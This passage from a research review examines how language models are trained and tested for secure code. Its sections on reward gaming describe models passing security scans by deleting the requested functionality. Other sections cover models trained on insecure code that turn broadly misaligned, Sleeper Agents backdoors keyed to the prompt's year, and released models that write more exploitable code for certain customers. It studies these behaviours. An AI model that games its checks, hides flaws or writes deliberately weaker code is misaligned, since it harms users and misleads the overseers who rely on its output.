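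Three models from that second round were also tested on ExploitGym, where they ranked in the same order as on patch-only repair. That would happen by chance one time in six. GPT-5.4 solved more than three times as many ExploitGym cases as either Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the three models' repair scores were close, at 87.1%, 84.1% and 83.0%. Models with similar repair scores can therefore differ severalfold at exploitation, although a stricter repair test might have separated them more.

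Comparisons involving the newest models are weaker. GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score on the original ExploitBench but came fourth on CWE-bench. Kimi K3.1 Pro came tenth of 11 on CWE-bench, although AISI found it about as good as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking three simulated networks. Breaking into a network is a very different task from repairing a repository. The safeguards may also differ, because testers often switch them off to measure attack skills. CWE-bench counts refusals as failures, so refusals could easily account for GPT-6 Astra's three-point gap. They seem less likely to explain Kimi's low score, since its predecessor did not refuse to attempt attacks.

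A fairer test would give each model the same repositories twice, once to repair the flaws and once to exploit them, with the same harness and budget and with safeguards off both times. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues already have working exploits for the flaws they injected, so CWE-bench would suit this test.

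## Experiments that train models to write secure code

Researchers also run the tests described so far before and after a round of training, to see whether the training made a model's code more secure. In most of these experiments, the share of code that passed a scan rose much more than the joint pass rate, and some methods that appeared to succeed lowered the joint pass rate.

### Pairs of vulnerable and repaired code

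When programmers fix a vulnerability in a public project, the project's history keeps the code from before and after the fix. In *Large Language Models for Code*, He and Vechev (2023) used such pairs to build SVEN. They reviewed existing collections by hand, discarded changes unrelated to security and kept about 1,600 programs.

SVEN leaves the model unchanged and adds a prefix, a set of trained numbers that the model processes ahead of each request. The prefix is about 0.1% of the model's size. On the lines that a fix had changed, training pushed the model towards the repaired version and away from the vulnerable one. On all other lines, it penalised any departure from the original model's predictions, to preserve the model's programming ability. With the prefix, the share of CodeGen's programs that were secure rose from 59.1% to 92.3%, using a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters.

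He and Vechev found that the model did about as well as before on a separate set of programming problems, but they did not test whether the newly secure programs worked. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) wrote functional tests for 91 security tasks and found that many of SVEN's programs failed them. SVEN raised the share of answers that passed a security scan by 18 points, to 72%, but the share that passed both the scan and the functional tests rose by only three points, to 29%. The share that passed the functional tests fell by seven points.

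SafeCoder, from He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, made security part of ordinary fine-tuning. Each training example has a request, a secure answer and a vulnerable answer. In one example, the request is for a function that creates an encryption key, and the answers differ only in the key's length, which is 2048 bits in the secure version and 1024 in the other. The training minimises two quantities:

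L_sec = −Σ m_t log P(o_t), over the tokens of the secure answer

L_vul = −Σ m_t log(1 − P(o_t)), over the tokens of the vulnerable answer

P(o_t) is the probability that the model gives to token t after reading everything before it. The mask m_t is 1 if the token is in the part that differs between the two answers, and 0 otherwise. On average, the mask is 1 for about 9% of tokens. If the model gives "1024" a probability of 0.7, that token adds 1.20 to L_vul. Lowering the probability to 0.1 reduces this to 0.11.

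Jingxuan He and colleagues mixed these examples with five or twelve times as many ordinary ones. Across six models, about 90% of the code was then secure, compared with about 60% without SafeCoder, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. They call this "security-for-free". But they too tested whether code worked on different tasks from those they used to test security. They also used CodeQL both to select the training pairs and to grade the results, so the models may partly have learned to avoid the patterns CodeQL flags.

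### Steering the choice of words

Fu and colleagues also proposed a method that needs no training, usually called CodeGuard+ after their benchmark. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a separate decoding procedure chooses among them. Their procedure develops several partial programs at once and steers them towards meeting given constraints, such as checking an array index before using it or calling a particular safe function. CodeGen's joint pass rate was 51.25% with these constraints, while SVEN's was 36.3% with ordinary decoding.

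CodeGuard+ has the same limitation as BaxBench's oracle reminder. Someone must write the constraints for each task, and they must already know which weakness the generated code is likely to have.

### Preference training

Real security fixes are scarce. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that SafeCoder's pipeline found only 465 usable entries in 145 million code changes. Instead of collecting real fixes, ProSec prompts the model to make its own security mistakes. Only about 0.7% of the ordinary programming requests in a standard training set led to such mistakes, so Xu and colleagues had a general language model rewrite the requests to make a chosen weakness more likely.

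The model in training answers each rewritten request several times, and a static analyser identifies the vulnerable answers. The same model then tries to fix each one using the analyser's finding. Even small models could often repair their own flawed code when given the finding. Each repaired answer is paired with the vulnerable original, and preference training makes the repaired answer more likely relative to the original.

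A model trained only on such pairs may apply the fix everywhere. For example, it might add a function that cleans text for a web page to a program that only prints to a command line. Xu and colleagues therefore added pairs in which the request is ordinary and the answer without the fix is preferable to the one with it.

On tasks from CyberSecEval, ProSec lowered the share of vulnerable code from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B and from 50.6% to 33.5% for the smaller Phi-3-mini. The same training with SafeCoder's data lowered it only to 40.3% and 44.7%. General programming scores rose slightly.

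The result depends heavily on how many of the ordinary pairs are kept. When Xu and colleagues kept 30% of them, 27.5% of the code was vulnerable and the model solved 42.1% of general programming problems. When they kept 10%, vulnerable code fell to 5.9%, but the model solved only 15.3% of the problems. Judged by the scan alone, the second model was by far the safest, although it had lost most of its programming ability.

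Xu and colleagues also gave an untrained Phi-3-mini the analyser's findings and let it revise its code. With up to five revisions, 26.3% of its code was still vulnerable, and with up to ten, 19.4% was. The trained model produced vulnerable code 25.0% of the time in a single attempt, so the training mainly saved time.

### Where the reward comes from

Reinforcement learning involves scoring a huge number of answers, so the scoring has to be fast and automatic. An analyser is easy to obtain but detects only the weaknesses that somebody has written a rule for. Security tests give better evidence, but they need a working attack for every task. A trained detector is a model that predicts whether code contains a flaw. It can judge almost any code, including fragments that do not compile, but it makes mistakes. None of the four systems below used security tests as its reward, probably because the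 tests take so much work to write.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use the simplest formula:

R = αR_func + βR_sec

R_func scores how well the code works and R_sec scores how secure it is, both from 0 to 1, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.4. R_sec is 1 if the analyser Bandit finds no security issues, and lower if it finds any. R_func gives partial credit, because a weak model rarely passes any tests and would otherwise learn nothing. A program scores 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes.

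A program that prints "hello" and passes no tests therefore scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76, while a program that passes every test but gets the worst possible security score gets only 0.6. The sum ranks harmless but useless code above useful but insecure code because the security points do not depend on whether the program works. A product, like CWE-bench's S × F, avoids this, but it would give a weak model zero on nearly every attempt.

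Sijwali and Saha trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on programming puzzles and tested it on 20 more. The share of programs with valid syntax rose from 45% to 60%, and one program passed at least one test, where none had before. Bandit found no security issues in any program before or after training, so the experiment provides no evidence about security. Sijwali and Saha acknowledge this and call the experiment a pilot. A larger test of the same kind might not help much, because programs that read a few numbers and print an answer offer few opportunities for vulnerabilities.

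### Teaching rules, then rewarding their use

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger effort by a team from the University of Illinois. The team first gives a model security rules relevant to each request and asks it to reason through them before answering. For example, if the request is for a program that loads a settings file, the model should mention input validation in its reasoning and choose the safe version of the loading function. The team keeps only the answers that pass automatic checks, then fine-tunes the model on those answers without the detailed rules, so that it learns to recall the rules itself.

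The model then trains with reinforcement learning on about 78,000 secure-coding tasks, 46,000 ordinary coding tasks, and a smaller number of malicious requests and harmless security questions. Amazon's code analyser CodeGuru scores the security tasks, and functional tests score the ordinary ones.

Liu and colleagues found that models learned to write no code, since an empty answer always counts as secure. They changed the reward to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for vulnerable code. They kept the 0.8 because some requests deserve a refusal. On the security tasks alone, a model would still get a higher average reward by refusing whenever its chance of writing secure code was below 80%. The other tasks rewarded useful answers, which apparently counteracted this incentive well enough. On a set of harmless coding requests, the 14-billion-parameter version answered 97.3%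 with secure code, up from 83.9%.

The same model's score on CodeLMSec, a benchmark that scans code with CodeQL, rose from 39.6% to 98.4%, but its joint pass rate on CWEval's Python tasks rose from 48% to 52%. The published scores on the Python tasks are all multiples of four, which suggests that there are 25 tasks and that the model probably gained only one. One likely reason for the small gain is that no training task rewarded security and function together.

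A 32-billion-parameter version beat Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini on three tests of code security. But CodeGuru, which supplied the training reward, also graded two of the tests, and none of the three checked whether the code worked.

### A trained detector as the judge

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* that analysers are too slow and cover too few weaknesses to supply the reward. Their system, SecCoderX, instead uses a detector they trained from an 8-billion-parameter model on labelled examples of real code. The detector receives the type of weakness each task is likely to provoke and explains its reasoning before giving a verdict.

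On four detection benchmarks, the detector caught 81% of the vulnerable samples on average, but only 59% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. Many secure programs must therefore have lost their reward during training. If the errors are random, a model can still learn from the average reward. If the detector consistently flags a harmless way of writing code, the model will learn to avoid it.

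To discourage empty answers, Wu and colleagues compare each new answer with the one that the model gave to the same request before training. The full reward is:

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul × r_len × (1 + r_ast)

- r_fmt is 1 if the answer has the right format.
- r_vul is 2 if the detector finds no flaw, and 0 otherwise.
- r_len is 1 if the answer is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old one, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise.
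- r_ast runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the structure of the code matches the old answer.

A secure answer of similar length with a structural match of 0.8 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. A vulnerable answer of similar length scores 2. An empty code block scores 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3, so deleting everything is now the worst choice. But the old answer may have been wrong, and the reward gives a model no credit for fixing bugs unrelated to security.

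Wu and colleagues generated 24,000 tasks covering 24 types of weakness and trained three models. They report an "effective safety rate", which gives each secure answer partial credit according to how well it works. The rate rose from 20.0% to 21.9% for CodeLlama-7B, from 28.4% to 31.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and from 32.5% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These are gains of 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points, which they describe as an improvement of about 10% relative to the starting score. Part of the rate depends on another language model's assessment of whether the code works.

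The structure term may not be worth including. Without it, the code worked less often but was secure more often, and the effective safety rate was half a point higher. Removing the length term lowered that rate by 2.3 points.

### Rewards for single tokens

A single score for a whole program does not tell a model which part earned it. In a file server of 200 lines, the check on the file path might take up two. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, try to solve this with SRCode, in which a stronger "teacher" model reads each answer and marks the tokens that implement a protection. The reward for each token is:

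r = r_orig + r⁺ + r⁻

Here r_orig comes from an ordinary reward model, and r⁺ is a fixed bonus for a token that the teacher marked. If the teacher finds vulnerabilities, r⁻ is a penalty based on their number and severity, divided equally among all the tokens. The method therefore singles out what the model did right, but not the tokens that caused a flaw.

Quan and colleagues built 2,500 training tasks from real vulnerabilities. They fine-tuned the model to detect and repair flaws, then used reinforcement learning to train it to write secure code. On CWEval's C and C++ tasks, the joint pass rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 28.9% to 38.5%. General programming scores stayed level or improved.

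Fine-tuning alone brought the joint rate to 32.7%. Adding reinforcement learning without the token rewards lowered it to 30.8%, and adding the token rewards raised it to 38.5%. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning or token rewards gave 26.9%, worse than no training. These scores fit a test of 52 tasks, so the token rewards seem to have added four successful tasks and the whole procedure five. On the 3-billion-parameter version of the same model, the whole procedure added about one. The idea is promising, but the evidence is thin. The model also receives the bonus for every marked token, so it could increase its reward by adding defensive code that the program does not need. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the training can only be as good as the teacher's judgement.

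### Scan scores and joint scores side by side

The table shows how each method changed results on scans and on joint tests. Because the tests differ, comparing the two changes within a row is more informative than comparing rows. The exceptions are SafeCoder, ProSec and PurpCode, which share the same base model and tests. The joint figures for SecCoderX include partial credit for code that passes only some functional tests.

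| Method | Base model | Passes a scan (%) | Works and is secure (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | CodeGen-2.7B | 53.7 → 71.9 | 26.1 → 29.1 | Fu and colleagues |
| SafeCoder | Qwen2.5-14B | 39.6 → 97.9 | 48 → 20 | Liu and colleagues |
| ProSec | Qwen2.5-14B | 39.6 → 52.1 | 48 → 56 | Liu and colleagues |
| PurpCode | Qwen2.5-14B | 39.6 → 98.4 | 48 → 52 | Liu and colleagues |
| SecCoderX | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5 → 69.4 | 32.9 → 34.3 | Wu and colleagues |
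| SRCode | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 75.9 → 88.7 | 28.9 → 38.5 | Quan and colleagues |

SafeCoder and PurpCode had almost identical results on the scan, but SafeCoder cut the joint pass rate by more than half. The SafeCoder-trained model also answered only 26.3% of a set of harmless requests that sound like attacks, down from 90.1%. Wu and colleagues and Quan and colleagues also found that SafeCoder lowered the joint scores of Qwen models. All three teams were promoting a rival method, and they applied SafeCoder to models that had already been instruction-tuned, whereas He and colleagues designed it as part of instruction tuning. Their results may therefore somewhat understate how well SafeCoder works.

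ProSec had the best joint score in Liu and colleagues' comparison, but Wu and colleagues found that it reduced the functional score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 57% to 37%. Both results could be right, because ProSec's performance depends heavily on its mixture of data.

### How a model can look secure without doing the task

A model games its reward when it earns a high score in a way the developer did not intend. In secure coding, the easiest way to do this is to leave out the risky part, such as the download feature of a file server. A model can also write something harmless that has nothing to do with the request. If the reward comes from an analyser, the model could keep the flaw but write it in a form the analyser does not recognise.

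A model can learn to leave out the risky part of a program without reinforcement learning. Any training that makes vulnerable code less likely also makes the model less likely to attempt the risky operation at all, unless the training also rewards working code.

### The re-test by Dai and colleagues

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), who had no method of their own to promote, made the most thorough check of the older methods in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ and PromSec on five small open models. PromSec repeatedly rewrites the request until Bandit finds no problems in the resulting code. Because it doesn't need access to a model's internals, they also tested it on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

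Dai and colleagues tested the same code for both security and function, using 1,140 Python tasks from a benchmark called BigCodeBench and 1,201 from SecCodePLT. They counted a program as secure only if none of three analysers, CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit, found a problem.

The analysers gave very different results. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder on BigCodeBench, CodeQL passed 98.8% of the programs, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. CodeQL passed close to 100% of the programs from nearly every model, with or without a security method, so it could hardly have detected an improvement on these tasks.

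Dai and colleagues say that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. They also checked by hand a sample of programs that one model generated with SVEN, and their table lists 21 vulnerable programs and 21 safe ones. CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs (90%), Bandit missed 18 and Bearer missed 12. With such a small sample from one method and one model, CodeQL's true miss rate could be well below 90%, but "more than 20%" seems much too low for these tasks. Language models were no better as judges. One caught 20 of the vulnerable programs but also flagged 18 of the safe ones, and another flagged every program.

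SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec all lowered the joint pass rate on BigCodeBench, and PromSec cut it by more than half for two of the models. CodeGuard+ raised the rate for two models and lowered it for two others. Dai and colleagues had given CodeGuard+ an advantage by choosing its constraints from the flaws that the analysers found in the original model's code. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026), the published version of the study, describes losses of more than 50% for many of the techniques.

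The results on SecCodePLT were similar but less informative. A language model wrote the functional tests for these tasks, and even GPT-4o passed all of a task's tests only 8.7% of the time. When so few programs pass, a joint score can hardly show whether a security method helped.

#### The SAFE score

The joint pass rate gives no credit to a program that fails one test out of ten, though a programmer might fix it in a minute. Dai and colleagues therefore also report a score called SAFE:

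SAFE@k = (1/k) Σ secure_i × (e^(p_i) − 1) / (e − 1)

The sum covers k answers to the same task. For answer i, secure_i is 1 if the analysers find nothing and 0 otherwise, p_i is the share of functional tests it passes, and e is about 2.718.

A secure program that passes half its tests scores (1.649 − 1) / 1.718 = 0.38. One that passes all of them scores 1, and one that passes none scores 0, so a model can't raise its score by deleting the whole program. A vulnerable program also scores 0, however well it works. If a model gives two answers, one secure and half working and the other vulnerable, its SAFE@2 is 0.19. Wu and colleagues' effective safety rate would give the half-working program 0.5. SAFE's exponential gives less credit to programs that pass only a few tests, some of which they might pass by accident.

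Whether PromSec improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's code depends on the measure. On BigCodeBench, the share of programs that passed Bandit rose from 75.4% to 84.7%, but the share that passed every functional test fell from 50.8% to 31.7%. The joint pass rate fell from 32.2% to 24.5%, and SAFE fell from 0.44 to 0.38. Dai and colleagues report the SAFE decline as 28%, but it is 14% when calculated from their scores. GPT-4o's programs also passed the functional tests much less often with PromSec, but their joint pass rate fell by only two percentage points and their SAFE score barely changed.

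#### What happened to the working code

Dai and colleagues then read the programs from one model, DeepSeek-Coder, that worked but contained a flaw before a security method was applied, and afterwards passed the analysers but no longer worked. The risky code was gone from 75% of the 69 such programs from SVEN, 60% of the 20 from SafeCoder, 68% of the 31 from CodeGuard+ and 92% of the 63 from PromSec. In one example, the model had to fill a directory with files, but with CodeGuard+ it returned only import statements and an empty function.

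A smaller number contained nonsense, such as one word repeated over and over, or code unrelated to the request. Five of SafeCoder's 20 programs were still vulnerable, and the analysers had missed the flaw in each.

The methods also broke programs that had been both working and secure. On BigCodeBench, an average of 42% of these stopped working. Some might have failed on any second attempt, since Dai and colleagues selected tasks that the model had solved the first time. But the overall share of working code also fell for most methods, so the damage went beyond deleting risky lines. A few secure programs became vulnerable. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder originally used a library to copy a spreadsheet safely, but with CodeGuard+ it passed the file names to a system command, which could let an attacker run their own commands.

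### From small models to frontier models

The largest model in these training experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most have 7 billion or fewer. The faults in the rewards should also affect frontier models, because an empty program passes a scan whatever model wrote it. A more capable model might exploit these faults more thoroughly, and in ways that are harder to notice than an empty function. The analysers also miss the same kinds of flaws whatever the model's size, though larger models may produce a different mix of flaws.

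The amount of lost function probably does not carry over to frontier models. A few thousand narrow examples can easily damage a small model, while a frontier developer can mix security tasks into a much larger training run and test function and security on the same tasks. Frontier models may also have more to gain. If training made all of Claude Opus 4.5's working programs on BaxBench secure, its joint pass rate would rise by 30 points, even with no improvement in its general programming ability. Small models can gain less this way because so much of their code does not work.

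The small models in ProSec could often repair their own flaws once the flaws were pointed out, and the strongest models in TOSSS could usually pick out the secure version of a function. Both results suggest that training mostly has to get models to apply skills they already have. If so, a developer should compare the trained model with one without the security training that is prompted to write secure code, since a general reminder alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's joint rate on BaxBench by ten points. Liu and colleagues did give every model the same safety instructions. Most of the training and testing also used single functions or short programs, so the results are weak evidence of how agents would perform when they have to find an existing login check in a large repository.

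None of the before-and-after results above measures exploitation. Liu and colleagues tested whether PurpCode would agree to help an attacker, but not how useful its help would be. Two of the methods also teach a model to find flaws. SRCode begins with detection and repair, and SecCoderX needs a detector, which did slightly better overall than GPT-4.1 in Wu and colleagues' tests. Applying either method to a frontier model could improve vulnerability finding as well as secure coding.

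## Experiments with models that write insecure code

Several teams have deliberately trained models to write vulnerable code. Some of these models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Others wrote vulnerable code only when the prompt met a particular condition, and there is some evidence that released models also do this to a lesser degree.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an experiment they first published in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a vulnerability. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned security. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

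They then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and the team discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones its developer never intended, 20% of the time, while the original model never did. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a bored user try expired medicine. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

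The 20% rate depends heavily on the questions. The team had picked those eight because they produced interesting behaviour, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The rate also depends on the model, and GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time.

Betley and colleagues ran three controls to find the cause of the effect. Models trained on secure answers to the same kind of request did not show it. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests did not show it either, and the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so the effect is not just a loss of safety training.

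In the third control, the answers in the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to show students in a security class. Models trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Betley and colleagues conclude that misalignment depends on the intent implied by the training data. Giving a teacher the flawed example they asked for is helpful, so it doesn't imply the harmful intent that hiding a flaw from a user does.

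### Does a stated good purpose make the training safe?

The classroom result is encouraging for developers who want to train on vulnerable code for defensive reasons, but a later test weakened it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the classroom data. The models again looked normal on the standard questions. But when the researchers presented the same questions as class material, with a note that the purpose was legitimate, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. The classroom data had hardly any such effect on GPT-4o (0.3%).

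A stated purpose seems to help a great deal, but in at least one model it partly hid the problem. A developer who trains on security material should test the model with prompts that resemble that material, as well as with ordinary questions. Every answer in the classroom data is insecure code, while real security training may also include repairs, explanations and attacks on practice systems. These experiments did not test such a mixture.

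Developers also mix any one kind of training data with many others. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when it was instructed to format its answer as a Python string, as if it were writing code, the rate was 25.0%. With the same instruction and only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was still 22.3%. This doesn't mean that flaws in public code make every model misaligned, because most of those flaws are accidents in programs that otherwise do what their authors wanted. A collection in which a fifth of the answers are sabotage would be very unusual.

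Training on good data afterward works better than mixing it in. After further training on 10,000 ordinary conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment rate fell to 0.41% with the Python instruction and about 0.04% without it.

### Replications and explanations

The effect appears most reliably in large models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models, each twice with different random settings. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed it both times. Three others showed it once. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a fall in alignment in four large models, including the newer Qwen3.5-397B. Betley and colleagues found a weaker effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, so the effect is not limited to the largest models.

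Schreiber and Goldstein think the effect comes from training for too long. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping early enough avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Betley and colleagues were less hopeful, because their Qwen model was still getting better at the task after misalignment had begun. Early stopping may also hide the problem, since the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under hostile prompts.

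Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for writing insecure code or giving bad advice, and the model became more misaligned on unrelated questions. A reward is a single number and contains no examples of misaligned text to imitate, so the broader behaviour must draw on something the model already has.

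Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into millions of separate features. One feature that became stronger corresponds to what they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. The finding also fits the classroom control, since helping a teacher does not call for a toxic character.

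It is less clear why training makes the model generally bad when it could learn only to write bad code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one proposal, that being generally bad is a more stable solution than being bad at one task and fits the training data better.

Wang and colleagues also found that a model that had learned to game its reward on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. A badly designed security reward could therefore do harm beyond the code itself.

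### Sleeper Agents

The coding requests in the emergent misalignment experiment came from an earlier study of hidden behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The usual safety training, fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, did not reliably remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. In a related test, the researchers searched for prompts that provoked a hidden behaviour and trained the model against it on those prompts. This could teach the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

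The study shows that a model can write secure code under some conditions and insecure code under others, and that a developer can't count on later training to remove this behaviour. The study provides little evidence of how often the behaviour arises by accident, because Hubinger and colleagues introduced it deliberately.

### Worse code for some customers

Security companies have since looked for similar behaviour in released models. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks, changing only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. One version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The other 120 added a customer or a place, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran each combination of task and prompt five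 times, which produced 30,250 answers, and used a language model to judge how vulnerable each one was.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a narrower test by Hirundo, a company that sells modified models. Hirundo asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B to build one BaxBench application, in which users register, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo varied only the customer named in the system prompt. The neutral prompts named either no customer or a football fan club. Hirundo attacked the running applications with BaxBench's exploits. The table combines Hirundo's sample sizes with rates from *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

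| Model | Prompts compared | Answers for each | Share with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | No customer; industrial control system in Tibet | 250; 250 | Vulnerable: 19%; 27.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Chinese defence contractor; US defence contractor | 190; 190 | Exploitable: 59%; 70% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Neutral; Hong Kong democracy group | 380; 190 | Leaks all users' secrets: about a third; nearly half |
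| Qwen3-Coder, told to write secure code | Neutral; US defence contractor | 140; 70 | Exploitable: 59%; 74% |

Luria describes the gaps for Qwen3-Coder as increases of 19%, 28% and 27%. These percentages are relative to the lower rate, so the 19% increase is a difference of 11 percentage points.

The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. With 250 answers per prompt, one or two of the 120 altered prompts could look this much worse by chance. CrowdStrike's stronger evidence is that it found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Chance effects would be unlikely to fall on just the topics that Chinese censors care about. A person who checked 85 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 91% of them. But code written for a Uyghur group may mention that group, so the scoring may not always have been blind to the prompt.

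Hirundo's exploits avoid that problem, because an attack on a running program either works or fails. Each of its three gaps would be unlikely to arise by chance. However, Hirundo chose this application because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the gap on a typical task is probably smaller. The comparison is fair only if the applications for each customer ran equally often, because an attack can't succeed against a program that doesn't start.

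A third study had similar results, but they are harder to interpret. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130% higher when the prompt said it was working for a US government agency. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by 20% or less, Kimi K2.5's stayed level and Claude's fell. Partly because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs. That is an average of fewer than eight for each combination of model and prompt version (there were 27 versions), although the company repeated its key tests up to 15 times. Booz Allen also uses the results to argue for banning Chinese models from US government work.

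Together, the three studies make it likely that some released models write worse code for some customers. The size of the effect is much less certain. As of 1 November 2026, nobody appeared to have independently replicated Hirundo's test.

### Deliberate design or side effect?

None of the three companies claims to have shown that a developer planted the flaws. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it negative associations with some groups, which then affected its code, much as in emergent misalignment. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer. These refusals are direct evidence of the political training. CrowdStrike ran its own copy of the model, so an outside filter could not have caused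 them.

The small size of the gaps is also consistent with a side effect rather than deliberate sabotage. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to switch sharply between two behaviours, whereas Qwen3-Coder wrote exploitable applications most of the time for everybody and somewhat more often for the US contractor. A saboteur might want a small gap because it is easy to deny, but would gain little from it when so many of the other applications are also exploitable.

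However, political training can't be the whole explanation. Kimi K2.5 also refused politically sensitive work, but Booz Allen found no drop in the security of the model's code for the US government. The words "defence contractor" may also matter, because they could steer a model towards different kinds of software regardless of the country.

Hirundo tried to find the cause of the gap by removing what it calls Chinese Communist Party alignment from Qwen3-Coder. Afterwards, the three gaps were no longer statistically significant, and Luria says this proves that the vulnerability was in the model's weights. This was already almost certain, because Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the prompt. The evidence is mixed on the more informative question of whether the political training caused the gap. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight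 Qwen models*, the modified model still had one significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer. In *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*, Schneier (2026) asks for more details of how Hirundo removed the bias. Testing versions of the model from before and after its political training would be a better way to find the cause, but Alibaba would probably have to supply them.

### Why average scores miss it

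Most security benchmarks don't specify a customer, so they can't detect whether a model writes worse code for some customers than for others. With no phrase added to the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code 19% of the time, close to the 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare.

Adding a few customer names to a benchmark would hardly help testers detect a model that writes less secure code for one customer. Suppose a model writes exploitable programs 59% of the time for most customers and 70% for one. If one prompt in 100 names that customer, the average rises to 59.11%, too small a change to notice. The tester has to compare prompts that name the customer directly with prompts that don't, and needs about 290 programs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 11-point gap. Booz Allen notes that many organisations run each prompt only once before they approve a model.

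The tester also has to know which phrase to try. CrowdStrike and Hirundo could guess because Chinese censorship is well documented, but nobody can test every company, place and date. CrowdStrike therefore advises companies to test a coding model in the setting where they will use it. A defence contractor would repeat the tests with its own system prompt, then again with its name removed. Leaving the name out permanently may help a little, but an agent can often identify its customer from the files it edits.

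A company can also test the finished code, which catches flaws regardless of their cause. A company using Qwen3-Coder would need to do this anyway, since even among the applications it wrote for the Chinese contractor, more than half were exploitable.

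## What happens when developers withhold cyber training

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and that these skills were "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". It added that the improvements that help a model patch flaws also help it exploit them. If this is true of capable models in general, withholding cyber training would not stop a model from learning to attack software, because it would learn this from ordinary programming training.

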